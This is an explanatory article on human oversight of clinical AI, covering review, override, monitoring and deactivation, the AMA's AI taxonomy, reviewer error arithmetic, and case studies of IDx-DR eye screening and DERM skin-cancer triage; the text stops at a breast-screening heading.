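# Human oversight of automated clinical decisions: replacing, reviewing, monitoring and switching off AI recommendations

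## What human oversight of a clinical algorithm can mean

Human oversight of automated clinical decisions is the work people do to catch and limit harm from software that diagnoses patients, scores their risk, sets a dose or refers them onward. Laws, hospital policies and research papers use the phrase for very different arrangements. It covers both a radiologist who signs off every report and a safety officer who monitors a program's error rates but never sees a patient. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law call for it. The paper judges oversight's effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that measure, oversight can fail, and it can also cause harm, because the people who intervene make mistakes.

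### From patient data to a recommendation

Much of this software is a neural network, a large mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A tool that looks for bleeding in head CT scans, an example that Gaube and colleagues use, receives each scan as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each point. The first layer of the network multiplies these numbers by weights, adds them up in many combinations and applies a simple rule to each sum, such as turning negative sums into zero. The next layer does the same with the results, and so on, until the network produces a single number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability of bleeding. Developers set the weights in training. They run the network on many scans labelled by experts, and an automatic procedure adjusts every weight slightly to shrink the gap between score and label. The score becomes a recommendation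 only once someone picks a threshold, say 0.3, above which the tool flags the scan. A lower threshold raises sensitivity (the share of people with a bleed whom the tool flags) and reduces specificity (the share of people without one whom it clears). A score near 0 or 1 can still be wrong, and the tool may not warn anyone when it is. The weights of a finished tool normally stay the same even if the hospital buys a new scanner or starts to see different patients. Developers call such a change in scanner or patients drift if the tool then performs differently than it did in testing.

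### When the person acts

A recommendation is the software's output for one patient, whether or not anyone has to act on it. People can intervene before or after it takes effect, or at the level of the whole system.

The most direct intervention is an override, in which a person sets aside the software's output in one case and makes the decision instead. For example, a radiologist may see blood on a CT scan that the software marked as clear, and report a bleed.

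Prior review is a standing rule that a clinician must approve, change or reject each recommendation before it takes effect. A right to override, by contrast, does not require anyone to look at the recommendation. *Clinical AI in Radiology* reports that human involvement in working radiology tools mostly takes the form of prior review, with radiologists reviewing and editing outputs before they enter the patient's record. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, treats the moment when a person can still stop an output as potentially the most consequential one for oversight (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025).

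In retrospective review, a clinician checks all or a sample of the decisions after they have taken effect. A senior radiologist who finds a missed bleed in last week's scans can have the hospital call the patient back, but the hours when treatment would have helped most may have passed.

Monitoring means tracking a system's performance over many patients to detect faults that single cases do not show. Suppose a hospital changes its scanner and the share of scans that the AI tool flags rises from 8% to 14%. Each extra flag looks like an ordinary false alarm to the radiologist who dismisses it, so the fault is visible only in the overall rate.

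Deactivation means switching a system off, temporarily or permanently, for one patient or a whole hospital. In Gaube and colleagues' example, a clinical lead suspends the tool for the affected conditions, tells the hospital's digital team and reports the fault to the vendor. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, advises that overseers need both the authority and the technical means to do this (European law has its own list of the powers an overseer must have). They also need a way to continue care once the software is off. For the CT tool, that means having enough radiologists to read every scan unaided, which a hospital may not have if it bought the tool because it was short of them.

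Some systems make unreviewed decisions, which take effect without a clinician judging the individual case. Many services combine reviewed and unreviewed decisions through deferral, in which the software or a rule passes selected cases to a clinician and the software handles the rest. How well deferral works depends on which cases are selected. The EDPS lists as a flawed assumption the belief that a system will hand over when it meets an unusual case. Even a system that registers high uncertainty may continue if its designers gave it no explicit mechanism for stopping.

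Gaube and colleagues distinguish seeing a fault from being able to act on it, and the distinction applies to all these forms of oversight. To see a fault, the overseer needs information that is available, noticeable and interpretable. To act on it, the overseer needs permission, skill and a workable intervention. The EDPS notes that an operator with the formal right to override may still hold back for fear of the consequences if the software turns out to have been right.

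### Two directions of "replacing"

The verb "replace" causes confusion in this field because it can mean either that software issues a decision without a clinician's review or that a clinician overrides the software's decision. Both can happen in one clinic on the same morning. For example, a program might clear nine patients with no doctor involved and defer the tenth to a doctor, who assesses that patient afresh.

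Professional bodies have been wary of the first meaning. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of physicians in the United States, maintains a taxonomy of medical AI in which one category is "autonomous". Frank, Jarrin and colleagues (2022), who worked on the taxonomy, deny in *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* that its terms mean that software replaces the physician. Yet their example of autonomous software, a retinal examination for diabetic eye disease, needs no physician to interpret the image. The software replaces the physician's judgement for that task, though not the rest of the physician's job. The AMA's later positions bar AI from the profession rather than from particular tasks. Under the policy described in the AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, AI cannot hold a physician's licence.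 In October 2026 the association added a framework for agentic AI (software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself). Bruce (2026) reported in *AMA* that the framework makes AI's clinical authority depend on evidence.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The usual labels for human involvement speak of a loop, the repeating cycle in which a system takes in data and produces an output. In Europe the standard definitions date from 8 April 2019, when a group of experts that the European Commission had set up presented its guidelines on AI. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) names three approaches to oversight, and the European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a policy paper of the same day, defines each:

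- Human in the loop: a person intervenes in every decision cycle of the system. The Commission adds that in many cases this is "neither possible nor desirable".
- Human on the loop: people can intervene while they design the system, and they monitor its operation.
- Human in command: people oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decide when and how to use it.

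Prior review fits the label "in the loop", and monitoring fits "on the loop". Other forms of oversight fit less neatly. The Commission places the ability to override a decision under "in command", alongside the choice not to use the system, and retrospective review of individual cases doesn't clearly fit any of the labels. The same paper has a principle that is more useful in practice than the labels, which is that, other things being equal, a system needs more testing and stricter governance the less oversight a person can exercise over it.

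Other writers use these terms differently. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes people on the loop as supervisors who intervene only when necessary, which leaves out the design stage. Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021), in *Let Me Take Over*, add "out of the loop" for tasks such as collision avoidance in cars, where a person would react too slowly. They also describe the drawbacks of each position. A person in the loop slows the process and may lack the information to contribute. A supervisor on the loop has to stay aware of what the system is doing and trust it to the right degree. People out of the loop lose the skill to take over when the system fails. Machine-learning researchers also use "human in the loop" for annotators who label training examples and never handle a patient's case. A vendor's claim that a product has a human in the loop therefore doesn't establish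 whether a clinician looks at each recommendation before it takes effect.

### Whether approving every output is oversight

Some researchers deny that prior review, which looks like the strictest form of oversight, is oversight at all. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, redefine "in the loop" and "on the loop" by the person's causal role. A person is in the loop, as a "gate", if the process cannot produce an effective output without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop, as a "switch", if the process runs by default and the person can prevent, modify or override its result. Baum and Laux point out that an older scale of automation levels moves from gate to switch between levels 5 and 6 without marking the change. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto before the computer acts.

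On their account, an overseer stands outside the decision process, prepared and able to step in and switch the system off, whereas someone who must click "approve" for every patient is part of that process. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that a routine approval step provides no oversight. The concern is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, even when other evidence contradicts it. The EDPS argues that if a clinician approves a decision mainly because the software recommended it, the process is in effect automated. It borrows the term "quasi-automation" for such cases and advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to treat the system as if it ran on its own.

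Nearly everyone else uses the word "oversight" differently. The Commission counts the human in the loop as a means of oversight. Gaube and colleagues, a group that includes both Baum and Laux, illustrate real-time oversight with a radiologist who corrects errors in an AI-generated report for one patient. The two usages differ less than they seem to, though, because Baum and Laux let one person hold both roles. The radiologist whose signature the process needs may also monitor it for faults. Baum and Laux consider this combination a problem, and say that someone independent should review the overall pattern of decisions and that the system should show the clinician where her judgement departs from independent benchmarks.

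Baum and Laux deny that the reviewer's signature proves anything, and they seem right. But the definition of oversight does not settle whether approval protects patients, which depends on how many wrong recommendations the reviewer stops and how many right ones she wrongly changes or rejects. A reviewer who reads the scan for herself and stops a wrong report has protected the patient, whatever her role is called. Someone who can intervene but does not have to may not look. Baum and Laux concede that moving a person from approving recommendations to this role can make the job harder, because it demands vigilance without the engagement that comes from taking part. The overseer can also lose her independence. In their example, a clinician in intensive care can override an early-warning system's priorities, but after long use has learned to see danger the way the system scores it.

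### The American Medical Association's taxonomy

The distinction between gate and switch also appears in Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the AMA's set of codes for medical services, which US insurers use to track and pay for care. Its Appendix S, in force since January 2022, sorts AI services by what the software produces and what the physician still has to do. The panel in charge of the codes revised the appendix in May 2026. The AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* explains that applicants had trouble telling the lower categories apart and that physicians wanted to know when an output could stand without their interpretation. The code set had one AI code when the taxonomy was introduced in 2021, and the panel has since accepted 43 under it.

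The AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, as revised, has three categories of software. Assistive software provides clinically relevant data but derives no score or classification and draws no conclusion; a physician or other qualified professional must interpret and report. Frank and colleagues gave computer-aided detection on mammograms as an example. Augmentative software derives something different in kind from its input, such as a risk score or an index, but doesn't interpret it independently. Adding, averaging or measuring is not enough to qualify. Their example was an estimate of blood flow through the heart's arteries, computed from a CT scan. Autonomous software provides an independent interpretation with no physician involved at the time, and has three levels.

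| Autonomous level | What the software does | If no clinician acts | What it takes to stop the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Recommends a diagnosis, treatment or other specific step | Nothing happens | Nothing; a clinician must act to carry it out |
| II | Recommends management that is about to begin | The action goes ahead | A clinician cancels it beforehand, for example after an alert |
| III | Starts management by itself | The action continues | A clinician notices and intervenes while it is under way |

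At level I, treatment requires the physician's approval. At level II, it goes ahead unless she cancels it. Appendix S calls for a "reasonable opportunity" to cancel but does not specify how long that is, so much depends on whether the alert reaches someone who is free to read it. At level III, treatment starts before anyone can object. The revised text requires physicians to oversee and review the software's performance at this level, typically over many interventions, to see whether treatment is reaching its goals.

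The 2026 wording is clearer than the 2022 original, which said that level II software initiated an option with a chance to override but "may require" a professional's action to implement it, leaving the default unclear. The word "autonomous" can still mislead, because level I software can interpret data by itself but cannot act on a patient by itself. The categories exist to choose wording for billing codes. A level III label describes what a product does and is not evidence that the product works safely.

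### How many errors remain after review

Whether a gate like the one at level I reduces errors is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a share e of the software's recommendations is wrong. A reviewer corrects a share c of the wrong ones and leaves the rest, so errors amounting to e(1 − c) of all cases survive. The reviewer also changes some recommendations that were right. If she spoils a share f of those, she adds new errors amounting to (1 − e)f. The error rate after review is the sum:

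e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Review helps only if this is smaller than e. Subtracting e from both sides leaves the condition that ec must exceed (1 − e)f, or

c/f > (1 − e)/e

The left side describes the reviewer. The right side is the number of correct recommendations for each incorrect one, which grows quickly as the software improves. For example, a reviewer of 1,000 cases might fix 60% of the incorrect recommendations and wrongly change 3% of the correct ones.

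| Share wrong before review | Wrong before | Corrected | Spoiled | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 120 | 24 | 104 |
| 5% | 50 | 30 | 28.5 | 48.5 |
| 1% | 10 | 6 | 29.7 | 33.7 |

With poor software, the reviewer nearly halves the errors. At an error rate of 5%, she corrects 30 errors and creates 28.5, so her 58.5 changes remove only 1.5 errors overall. At 1%, errors more than triple, from 10 to about 34, and five out of six of her changes are for the worse. Her c and f are the same in every row. Their ratio, c/f, is 20, so she breaks even when the software gets one recommendation in 21 wrong, or about 4.8%. To reduce errors at 1% while still catching 60% of them, she would have to spoil fewer than about six right recommendations in a thousand.

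Catching errors is therefore only half of a reviewer's record. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends measuring responses to correct and to incorrect outputs separately, having found that both vary with the task and with the way the software supports the user. A pair of such figures comes from outside medicine. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos into which the researchers had planted errors. The experts disputed 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. If every dispute led to the right correction or to a spoiled rating, such review would pay only where the AI was wrong more than about 18% of the time. (In fact the experts often recognised a problem and left their own rating unchanged.)

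*Beyond AI advice* (2026) shows that a high rate of rejecting wrong AI advice can be misleading. When people's own judgement differed from the AI's advice, they rejected 80% of the wrong advice but accepted only 34% of the right advice. The study compared this with a procedure in which a person and the AI judge independently and a second person settles disagreements. These tiebreakers rejected 47% of the AI's wrong answers and accepted 71% of its right ones. The tiebreak procedure was more accurate overall because right answers were far more common than wrong ones.

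The formula assumes that all errors are equally harmful, which is often untrue in clinical work. If a corrected error would have done harm H on average and a spoiled recommendation does harm S, review reduces total harm when ecH exceeds (1 − e)fS. In the 1% row that means 6H against 29.7S, so review is worthwhile if the errors it removes are at least five times as harmful as the ones it adds. A reviewer who catches missed haemorrhages but orders some needless repeat scans could easily meet that condition, while one who dismisses correct flags would not. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 55% of the largest planted errors and 29% of the smallest, which is some reason to expect that review tends to remove the more harmful errors. But the opposite can also happen. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians with an AI that withheld some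 of its outputs. Their false positives fell back to the level they had without AI, but their missed cases stayed above it, a difference that a single count of errors would have hidden.

The formula also leaves out the reviewer's time. At two minutes a case, 1,000 reviews take 33 hours. In the 5% row those hours prevent one and a half errors, which is 22 hours of a clinician's work for each. The clinician could have used that time to see other patients, and a patient with a bleed may deteriorate while the recommendation waits for approval. Deferral, in which the software passes only the doubtful cases to the reviewer, is an obvious way to save time. If the software passes on 100 of the 1,000 cases, and these include 30 of the 50 wrong recommendations, the same reviewer leaves 14 errors in that batch and the other 20 go through unreviewed. That makes 34 errors instead of 48.5, in a tenth of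 the reviewing time. The result depends on how well the software picks out the doubtful cases.

A less visible assumption is that c and f stay the same when e changes. Reviewers who almost never meet an error have less reason to look for one. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poor at long passive monitoring and that productivity targets can reward quick acceptance. Faas and colleagues followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with students. The tutors most disliked the repetitiveness of the work and not seeing whether their corrections had any effect. A catch rate from a test with many planted errors may therefore be too high for a clinic where errors are rare. The spoiling rate may also be too high, because reviewers who change fewer recommendations have fewer chances to spoil a correct one.

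The formula compares reviewed software with unreviewed software, but a hospital considering deactivation needs to compare the reviewed software with clinicians working without it. If those clinicians would get 40 of the 1,000 cases wrong, the hospital should switch off the tool with the 5% error rate, because reviewing every recommendation only reduces its errors from 50 to 48.5.

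## Diabetic eye screening with no clinician reading the image

Diabetic retinopathy is damage from diabetes to the small blood vessels of the retina. It is the main cause of blindness in working-age Americans. Treatment works best early, often before the patient notices anything, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations, but fewer than half follow the recommended schedule. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that screens for the disease in primary care without a clinician interpreting the photographs. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes it as the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA authorised in any field of medicine. The maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, has since renamed it LumineticsCore.

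### From the camera to the result

A clinic staff member photographs each eye twice, once centred on the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye) and once on the fovea (the spot of sharpest vision). In the trial, the operators had never photographed an eye before and had four hours of training. The operator uploads the four photographs to the maker's server.

An image-quality algorithm first checks whether the images cover the right area of the retina and whether focus, colour balance and exposure are good enough. Within seconds it returns a pass or a reason for failure. Under the trial's protocol, after three failed attempts the operator widened the patient's pupils with eye drops and tried up to three more times. If those attempts also failed, the patient got no result.

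Usable photographs go to the diagnostic algorithm. Unlike the head-scan tool, IDx-DR has separate detectors for the lesions typical of retinopathy: microaneurysms (tiny bulges in vessel walls), haemorrhages and exudates (fatty deposits from leaking vessels). Most of the detectors are neural networks trained on more than a million small patches of retinal images. A separately trained algorithm combines the detectors' outputs and applies a fixed threshold. Abràmoff and colleagues expect this design to reduce racial bias because the lesions look the same in every group. Their trial found no significant effect of race or ethnicity on accuracy.

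According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018), the two possible results are "More than mild diabetic retinopathy detected: refer to an eye care professional" and "negative for more than mild diabetic retinopathy; rescreen in 12 months".

According to the FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics reproduces, the clinic should immediately refer a patient with a positive result to an eye-care provider. It should retest or refer a patient whose photographs gave no result, since the cause may be a cataract or advanced retinopathy, and strongly encourage a patient with a negative result to return for another test. Someone still has to make the referral after a positive result, much as at the lowest autonomous level in the AMA's taxonomy, but a patient with a negative result goes home without anyone having to act.

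### The 2018 trial

The software's maker paid for the trial, but a contractor locked the software beforehand and denied the company access to the results. Between January and July 2017, ten primary care practices enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Partway through, recruiters began seeking people with poorly controlled blood sugar to make sure the trial included enough cases of retinopathy.

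After clinic staff had run IDx-DR on a patient, a certified photographer took wide-angle stereoscopic photographs and a scan of retinal thickness. The photographs covered more than twice as much of the retina as the images IDx-DR used. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote without seeing the software's output. A patient counted as having the disease if either eye reached level 35 on the standard severity scale or had significant macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina.

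Both the software and the readers produced a result for 819 patients. Of the 198 with the disease, IDx-DR flagged 173 and missed 25. Of the 621 without it, the software cleared 556 and flagged 65. After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and specificity 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%). Among patients whom the readers could grade, 96.1% had photographs that the software could use. Of the 33 who did not, 10 had the disease, so it matters that the clinic refers them. (The FDA's summary gives 38 such patients in one passage.)

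The software's estimated sensitivity was above 85%, which Abràmoff and colleagues describe as exceeding their target. However, the confidence interval extends below 85%, and the formal test was whether sensitivity exceeded 75%. The trial also lacked reference grades for 40 patients. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

Most of the patients IDx-DR missed had milder disease. It flagged every patient at severity level 43 or above, including all 16 with the most advanced form. The thickness scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 patients, and the software flagged 16 of them. The Wisconsin readers recognised the swelling from photographs in only 6 of the 19, so a human check of the same kind of image would not necessarily have done better. Abràmoff and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining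 patients directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same severity standard. Those studies involved other patients, but they make it hard to assume that relying on a specialist's reading is safer.

### Missed and needless referrals per 1,000 patients

Retinopathy was more common in the trial than in many clinics. If 10% of patients have more than mild disease, the trial's adjusted figures give the following for every 1,000 patients with usable photographs:

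| Result | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, referred | 87 | 84 | 171 |
| Negative, rescreened in 12 months | 13 | 816 | 829 |

Per 1,000 patients, the confidence intervals range from 9 to 18 missed cases and from 66 to 105 unnecessary referrals. About half of the people who test positive have the disease, compared with 73% in the trial, where the disease was more common. If another 39 patients go to a specialist because their photographs are unusable, specialists see about 203 of the 1,000 patients instead of all of them.

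Every positive result leads to a human examination, which corrects the 84 needless referrals but uses an appointment for each. Nobody checks the 829 negatives, so the 13 errors among them go uncorrected. Suppose the clinic hired the reviewer from the earlier example, who catches 60% of errors and wrongly changes 3% of correct results, and had her read only the negatives. At two minutes a patient, she would spend about 28 hours, find 8 of the 13 missed patients and refer another 24 people needlessly. A well-staffed service might consider three and a half hours for each patient found worthwhile, but a clinic that bought the software because it had no one to read photographs could not do this review.

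In its decision, the FDA relied instead on repeat screening, reasoning that retinopathy progresses slowly and that later tests would catch what earlier ones missed. If each year's test were independent, a second one would cut the 13 missed patients to about 2. But a separate study in the FDA's own summary gives reason to doubt that the tests are independent. Operators put 24 people through the whole procedure ten times each, and 23 of them got the same result every time. The software will therefore probably miss the same retina again until the disease gets worse. The trial suggests that it will detect the disease at that point, provided the patient comes back.

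### Whether patients get examined and treated

An accurate screening test helps only if people take it. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, randomised 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes. One group had the AI examination during a visit to the diabetes clinic, and the other got a referral to an eye-care provider and a scripted talk on why the eye examination mattered. All 81 patients in the AI group completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of the control group within six months. Much of that difference comes from sparing families a second trip, an advantage that any test done during the clinic visit would share.

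Of the 25 patients with a positive result, 16 (64%) saw an eye-care provider within six months. Wolf and colleagues compare this with the control group's 22%, but the comparison is loose, because it sets people who had just heard that they had an eye disease against people who had heard only that they should get checked. A retina specialist's later review of the photographs put sensitivity at 100% and specificity at 78.9%, which implies that 15 of the 25 positives were false alarms. (The patients were also younger than the FDA's authorisation allows.)

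Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues tested the software at an eye clinic in Bangladesh where demand far exceeded capacity (*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, 2023). They randomised 105 clinic days, 51 of them to the intervention. Eligible patients had the AI examination every day, but a negative result let them finish without seeing a specialist only on intervention days. On those days, 331 of 494 patients finished without seeing a specialist. The clinic completed 1.59 visits by people with diabetes per specialist hour on intervention days, 40% more than the 1.14 on control days.

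The specialists saw 1.12 patients with diabetes an hour on both intervention days (858 patients in 763 hours) and control days (920 in 819 hours), so the whole gain came from visits that the software completed. Other patients took the freed places. The number of treatments the clinic scheduled per day did not differ significantly (0.61 against 0.70). With three specialists at a single clinic, the trial could not show whether the software saved anyone's sight. Both trials had an author with ties to the maker.

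More recent work from ordinary practice focuses on whether patients act on a referral. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (2025) reviews six studies. In one American cohort, which used IDx-DR alongside human graders, 35.5% of patients attended follow-up within three months, against 12% in the comparison group. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* (2026) describes a trial in Rwanda where attendance rose from 39.6% to 51.5% when patients heard an AI-supported result at once instead of waiting for a human grader. A further review, *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (2026), still calls attendance after referral "sub-optimal".

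If 64% of the 87 correctly referred patients attend, 31 never reach a specialist, compared with the 13 patients the screening missed. At Rwanda's attendance rate, 42 never reach one. A clinic with spare staff time might protect more people's sight by phoning patients who missed their appointments than by rereading negative photographs.

### What oversight remains, and what is lost

Because no clinician judges the photographs, much of the oversight of IDx-DR comes from limits on its use. The FDA authorised it only for adults aged 22 or over with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and only with one model of camera, the Topcon NW400. The camera rule prevents one source of drift. The maker must also follow a protocol that defines which software changes need a new FDA submission. *Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Systemic Complications From Retinal Findings* (2026) gives sensitivities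 of about 96% for EyeArt and 92–93% for AEYE-DS, two later rivals. AEYE-DS works with handheld cameras.

The maker accepts contractual liability in place of the clinician, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) calls "innovative but exceptional". This gives the maker a financial reason to keep errors rare, but it does not help anyone find them. A patient who loses sight years after a false negative may have trouble tracing the loss to the test.

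Monitoring is the weak point, because the FDA's conditions cover testing before sale, training, labelling and software changes but don't require clinics to have a specialist check a sample of negative results. The FDA's public *Total Product Life Cycle* database lists one adverse-event report for this whole type of device. The report, from 2025, mentions glaucoma and raised pressure in the eye but not the product or the circumstances. The maker of IDx-DR says more than 1,000 clinics use it, and a sensitivity of 87% means that it misses some cases, so the single report is more likely due to misses going unnoticed than to misses being rare. Outside the US, *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025) evaluated a different system after it had screened about 600,000 patients, partly to check for drift.

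A specialist might also notice other diseases. In the 2018 trial, the Wisconsin readers saw an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, in 11 patients, of whom IDx-DR flagged 5. They saw signs associated with macular degeneration in 26 patients, of whom IDx-DR flagged 13. The flagged patients were referred for suspected retinopathy, not for these other signs, so their referral was a matter of luck. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about 2 of the 6 patients with enlarged cups whom IDx-DR cleared had some form of glaucoma.

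The FDA says patients should see an eye-care provider as usual, and that these visits will also catch some of the missed retinopathy. But the reason for having the software is that so many patients don't go. A patient who never had eye examinations loses nothing by having a narrow one, but one who went every year may be worse off if they now take a negative result to mean their eyes are healthy. In the youth trial, 57% of the AI group said they were likely to choose a dilated examination by an eye-care provider next time, compared with 80% of the control patients who had completed one. Only 15 of those control patients answered, and the difference could be chance.

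### DERM and the patients a dermatologist would have seen

DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, is a harder case because its patients already have an appointment that they could lose. In England, a GP who suspects skin cancer makes an urgent referral. Staff then photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens, and DERM assigns it to a type, choosing the most serious if the lesion shows features of several. If the type is a cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case remotely. If it is benign, the service can discharge the patient from the urgent pathway with the result and advice to watch the lesion.

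Hospitals can run DERM with or without a "second read", in which a clinician checks the cases it would discharge. Without the second read, DERM's recommendation to discharge becomes a decision that no clinician reviews. Breast screening programmes have tried a smaller change, replacing one of two human readers with AI. A patient who tests negative with IDx-DR gets a date for the next test, whereas a patient whom DERM discharges has to notice a change and come back.

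The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which technologies to use, at first proposed only more research. NICE's final guidance, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), lets the NHS use DERM for three years while the company gathers evidence. It requires regular monitoring of accuracy and a clinician's review for people with black or brown skin. One of the main studies had no participants with black skin, and in another they made up 1%. The company's own data showed no missed cancers in people with darker skin, but NICE considered the numbers too small.

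NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises hospitals to consider starting with a second read and says they can move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence". NICE reviewed its guidance in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged. Its accompanying *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025), revised that month, says the evidence is still not sufficient for a full recommendation for routine use. The revision asks for data on DERM both with and without clinician review, and moves the comparison of DERM's accuracy with that of remote dermatologists from essential to supporting evidence.

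The monitoring data in the guidance run from April 2020 to November 2023 and cover 85,955 lesions in 72,390 people. Sensitivity was 97% for all skin cancers and 95% for melanoma. Only 27,747 of the lesions came from hospital services using a recent version of DERM and had a final outcome to check against. In one direct comparison, DERM found 94.0% of cancers and remote dermatologists found 97.0%. In another, DERM found 96.0% and dermatologists who saw patients in person found 93.8%. The confidence intervals overlap, but neither study tested equivalence. DERM's specificity matched that of the remote dermatologists at about 73%, but was only 45% in the other study, compared with 77% for the dermatologists who saw patients in person.

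*NHS report touts effectiveness of Skin Analytics' DERM AI melanoma tool* (Philpott, 2024) gives a more favourable figure, reporting that 99.8% of the lesions DERM cleared were free of cancer, compared with 98.9% for dermatologists in person. But only about 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be cancer, so discharging every patient unseen would be right about 94% of the time.

NICE also reports that if DERM alone finds 95% of cancers, a second read could raise that to about 98%. It adds that second readers at two hospital trusts overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges DERM proposed. These figures can be combined with NHS England's estimate that DERM can discharge about 30% of cases to give a rough estimate for 1,000 people referred, of whom 60 have cancer. DERM proposes to discharge 300 people, 3 of whom have cancer. Second readers keep 120 to 150 of the 300 on the urgent pathway, including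 about 2 of the 3 with cancer. At the company's price of £17 a read, each extra cancer found costs about £2,800, before the cost of the added appointments.

These readers catch 60% of the errors, as the hypothetical reviewer of negative eye results did, but they reverse at least 40% of the correct discharges, whereas she reversed only 3% of the correct negative results. Some of the reversals may have helped the patient, since DERM recognises only a few benign conditions and a dermatologist might diagnose another. Counting only cancer, the second read does more good than harm if missing a cancer is at least 65 to 85 times as bad as keeping a healthy person on the pathway. Many people would readily accept that ratio for melanoma. But each extra urgent appointment also delays someone else's, and NICE still wants to find out, among other things, whether DERM frees any appointments overall, with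 or without the second read.

### Access and the right to a human

Supporters of unreviewed decisions point to the delays patients face when specialists are scarce. The English dermatology service had 659 consultants in 2021 and 159 full-time vacancies. In 2023/24, 120,000 people on the urgent skin cancer pathway waited longer than the 28-day standard for an answer. One respondent in NICE's *Consultation comments and responses* argued that it was not feasible to add consultants or have each one see more patients, so software had to remove the benign cases first. Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop* adds that routine checks burden clinicians, erode their skills and let manufacturers shift risk onto them. Hardian advises device makers, who gain if regulators drop such checks, but its point about liability has some merit. The maker of IDx-DR accepts liability for a product that no clinician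 checks, whereas a clinician who signs off a result may be held responsible for it.

Patients are more divided. In Bangladesh, all 331 people who finished with the software alone said they were satisfied with getting their result that way. Many people offered DERM by English services supported AI as part of their assessment but would have liked to see a dermatologist too. The lay members of NICE's committee worried about missed cancers. They also expected that some patients would not trust a discharge by software and would go back to their GP, which would use up some of the time saved.

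Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, demand human review for patients in sub-Saharan Africa, where the shortage of specialists is far worse. They write that tuberculosis screening in Tanzania uses software to classify chest X-rays in places with no trained reader. Patients do not learn that software made the judgement and have no formal way to ask a clinician to verify it. A patient with a false negative goes home and can infect others. Brown and Yamoah want consent that mentions the software, explanations suited to local conditions, and a structural requirement that humans can override the software. Their evidence is thinner for Zambia, where they infer much of the problem from studies that do not discuss what patients knew.

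Giving patients a right to human review on request would take much less specialist time than reviewing everyone. If one in twenty of the 829 people with a negative eye result asked for a human reading, a specialist could read their photographs in under an hour and a half, compared with 28 hours for the whole group. The specialist could work in another city, so even a poor region might be able to afford it. NHS England's advice provides part of this protection. It recommends informed consent before DERM analyses any image, and a patient who knows about the software can decline it.

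Such a right would help skin patients more than eye patients. Someone whom DERM has discharged can notice that the mole is growing. Early retinopathy has no symptoms, so the 13 people with a false negative have no more reason to ask for a second opinion than the 816 whose result is correct. Finding them requires either a better test or a specialist who rereads a sample of negative results whether or not patients ask.

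## Breast screening in which software replaces one of two readers

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists examine every screening mammogram (breast X-ray). Each reader either clears the woman or proposes recalling her for further tests and perhaps a biopsy. If a case is difficult, two radiologists decide together at a consensus meeting. German readers work independently, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, while in the Skåne region of southern Sweden the second reader sees the first one's assessment.

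Double reading takes a lot of labour. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. The second radiologist therefore reads about 2,300 mammograms for each extra cancer, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. Two readers still miss some tumours. When researchers re-examined the last mammograms of women with an interval cancer (one diagnosed between screening rounds), 20% to 30% of the images showed highly suspicious signs.

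### How MASAI shares out the reading

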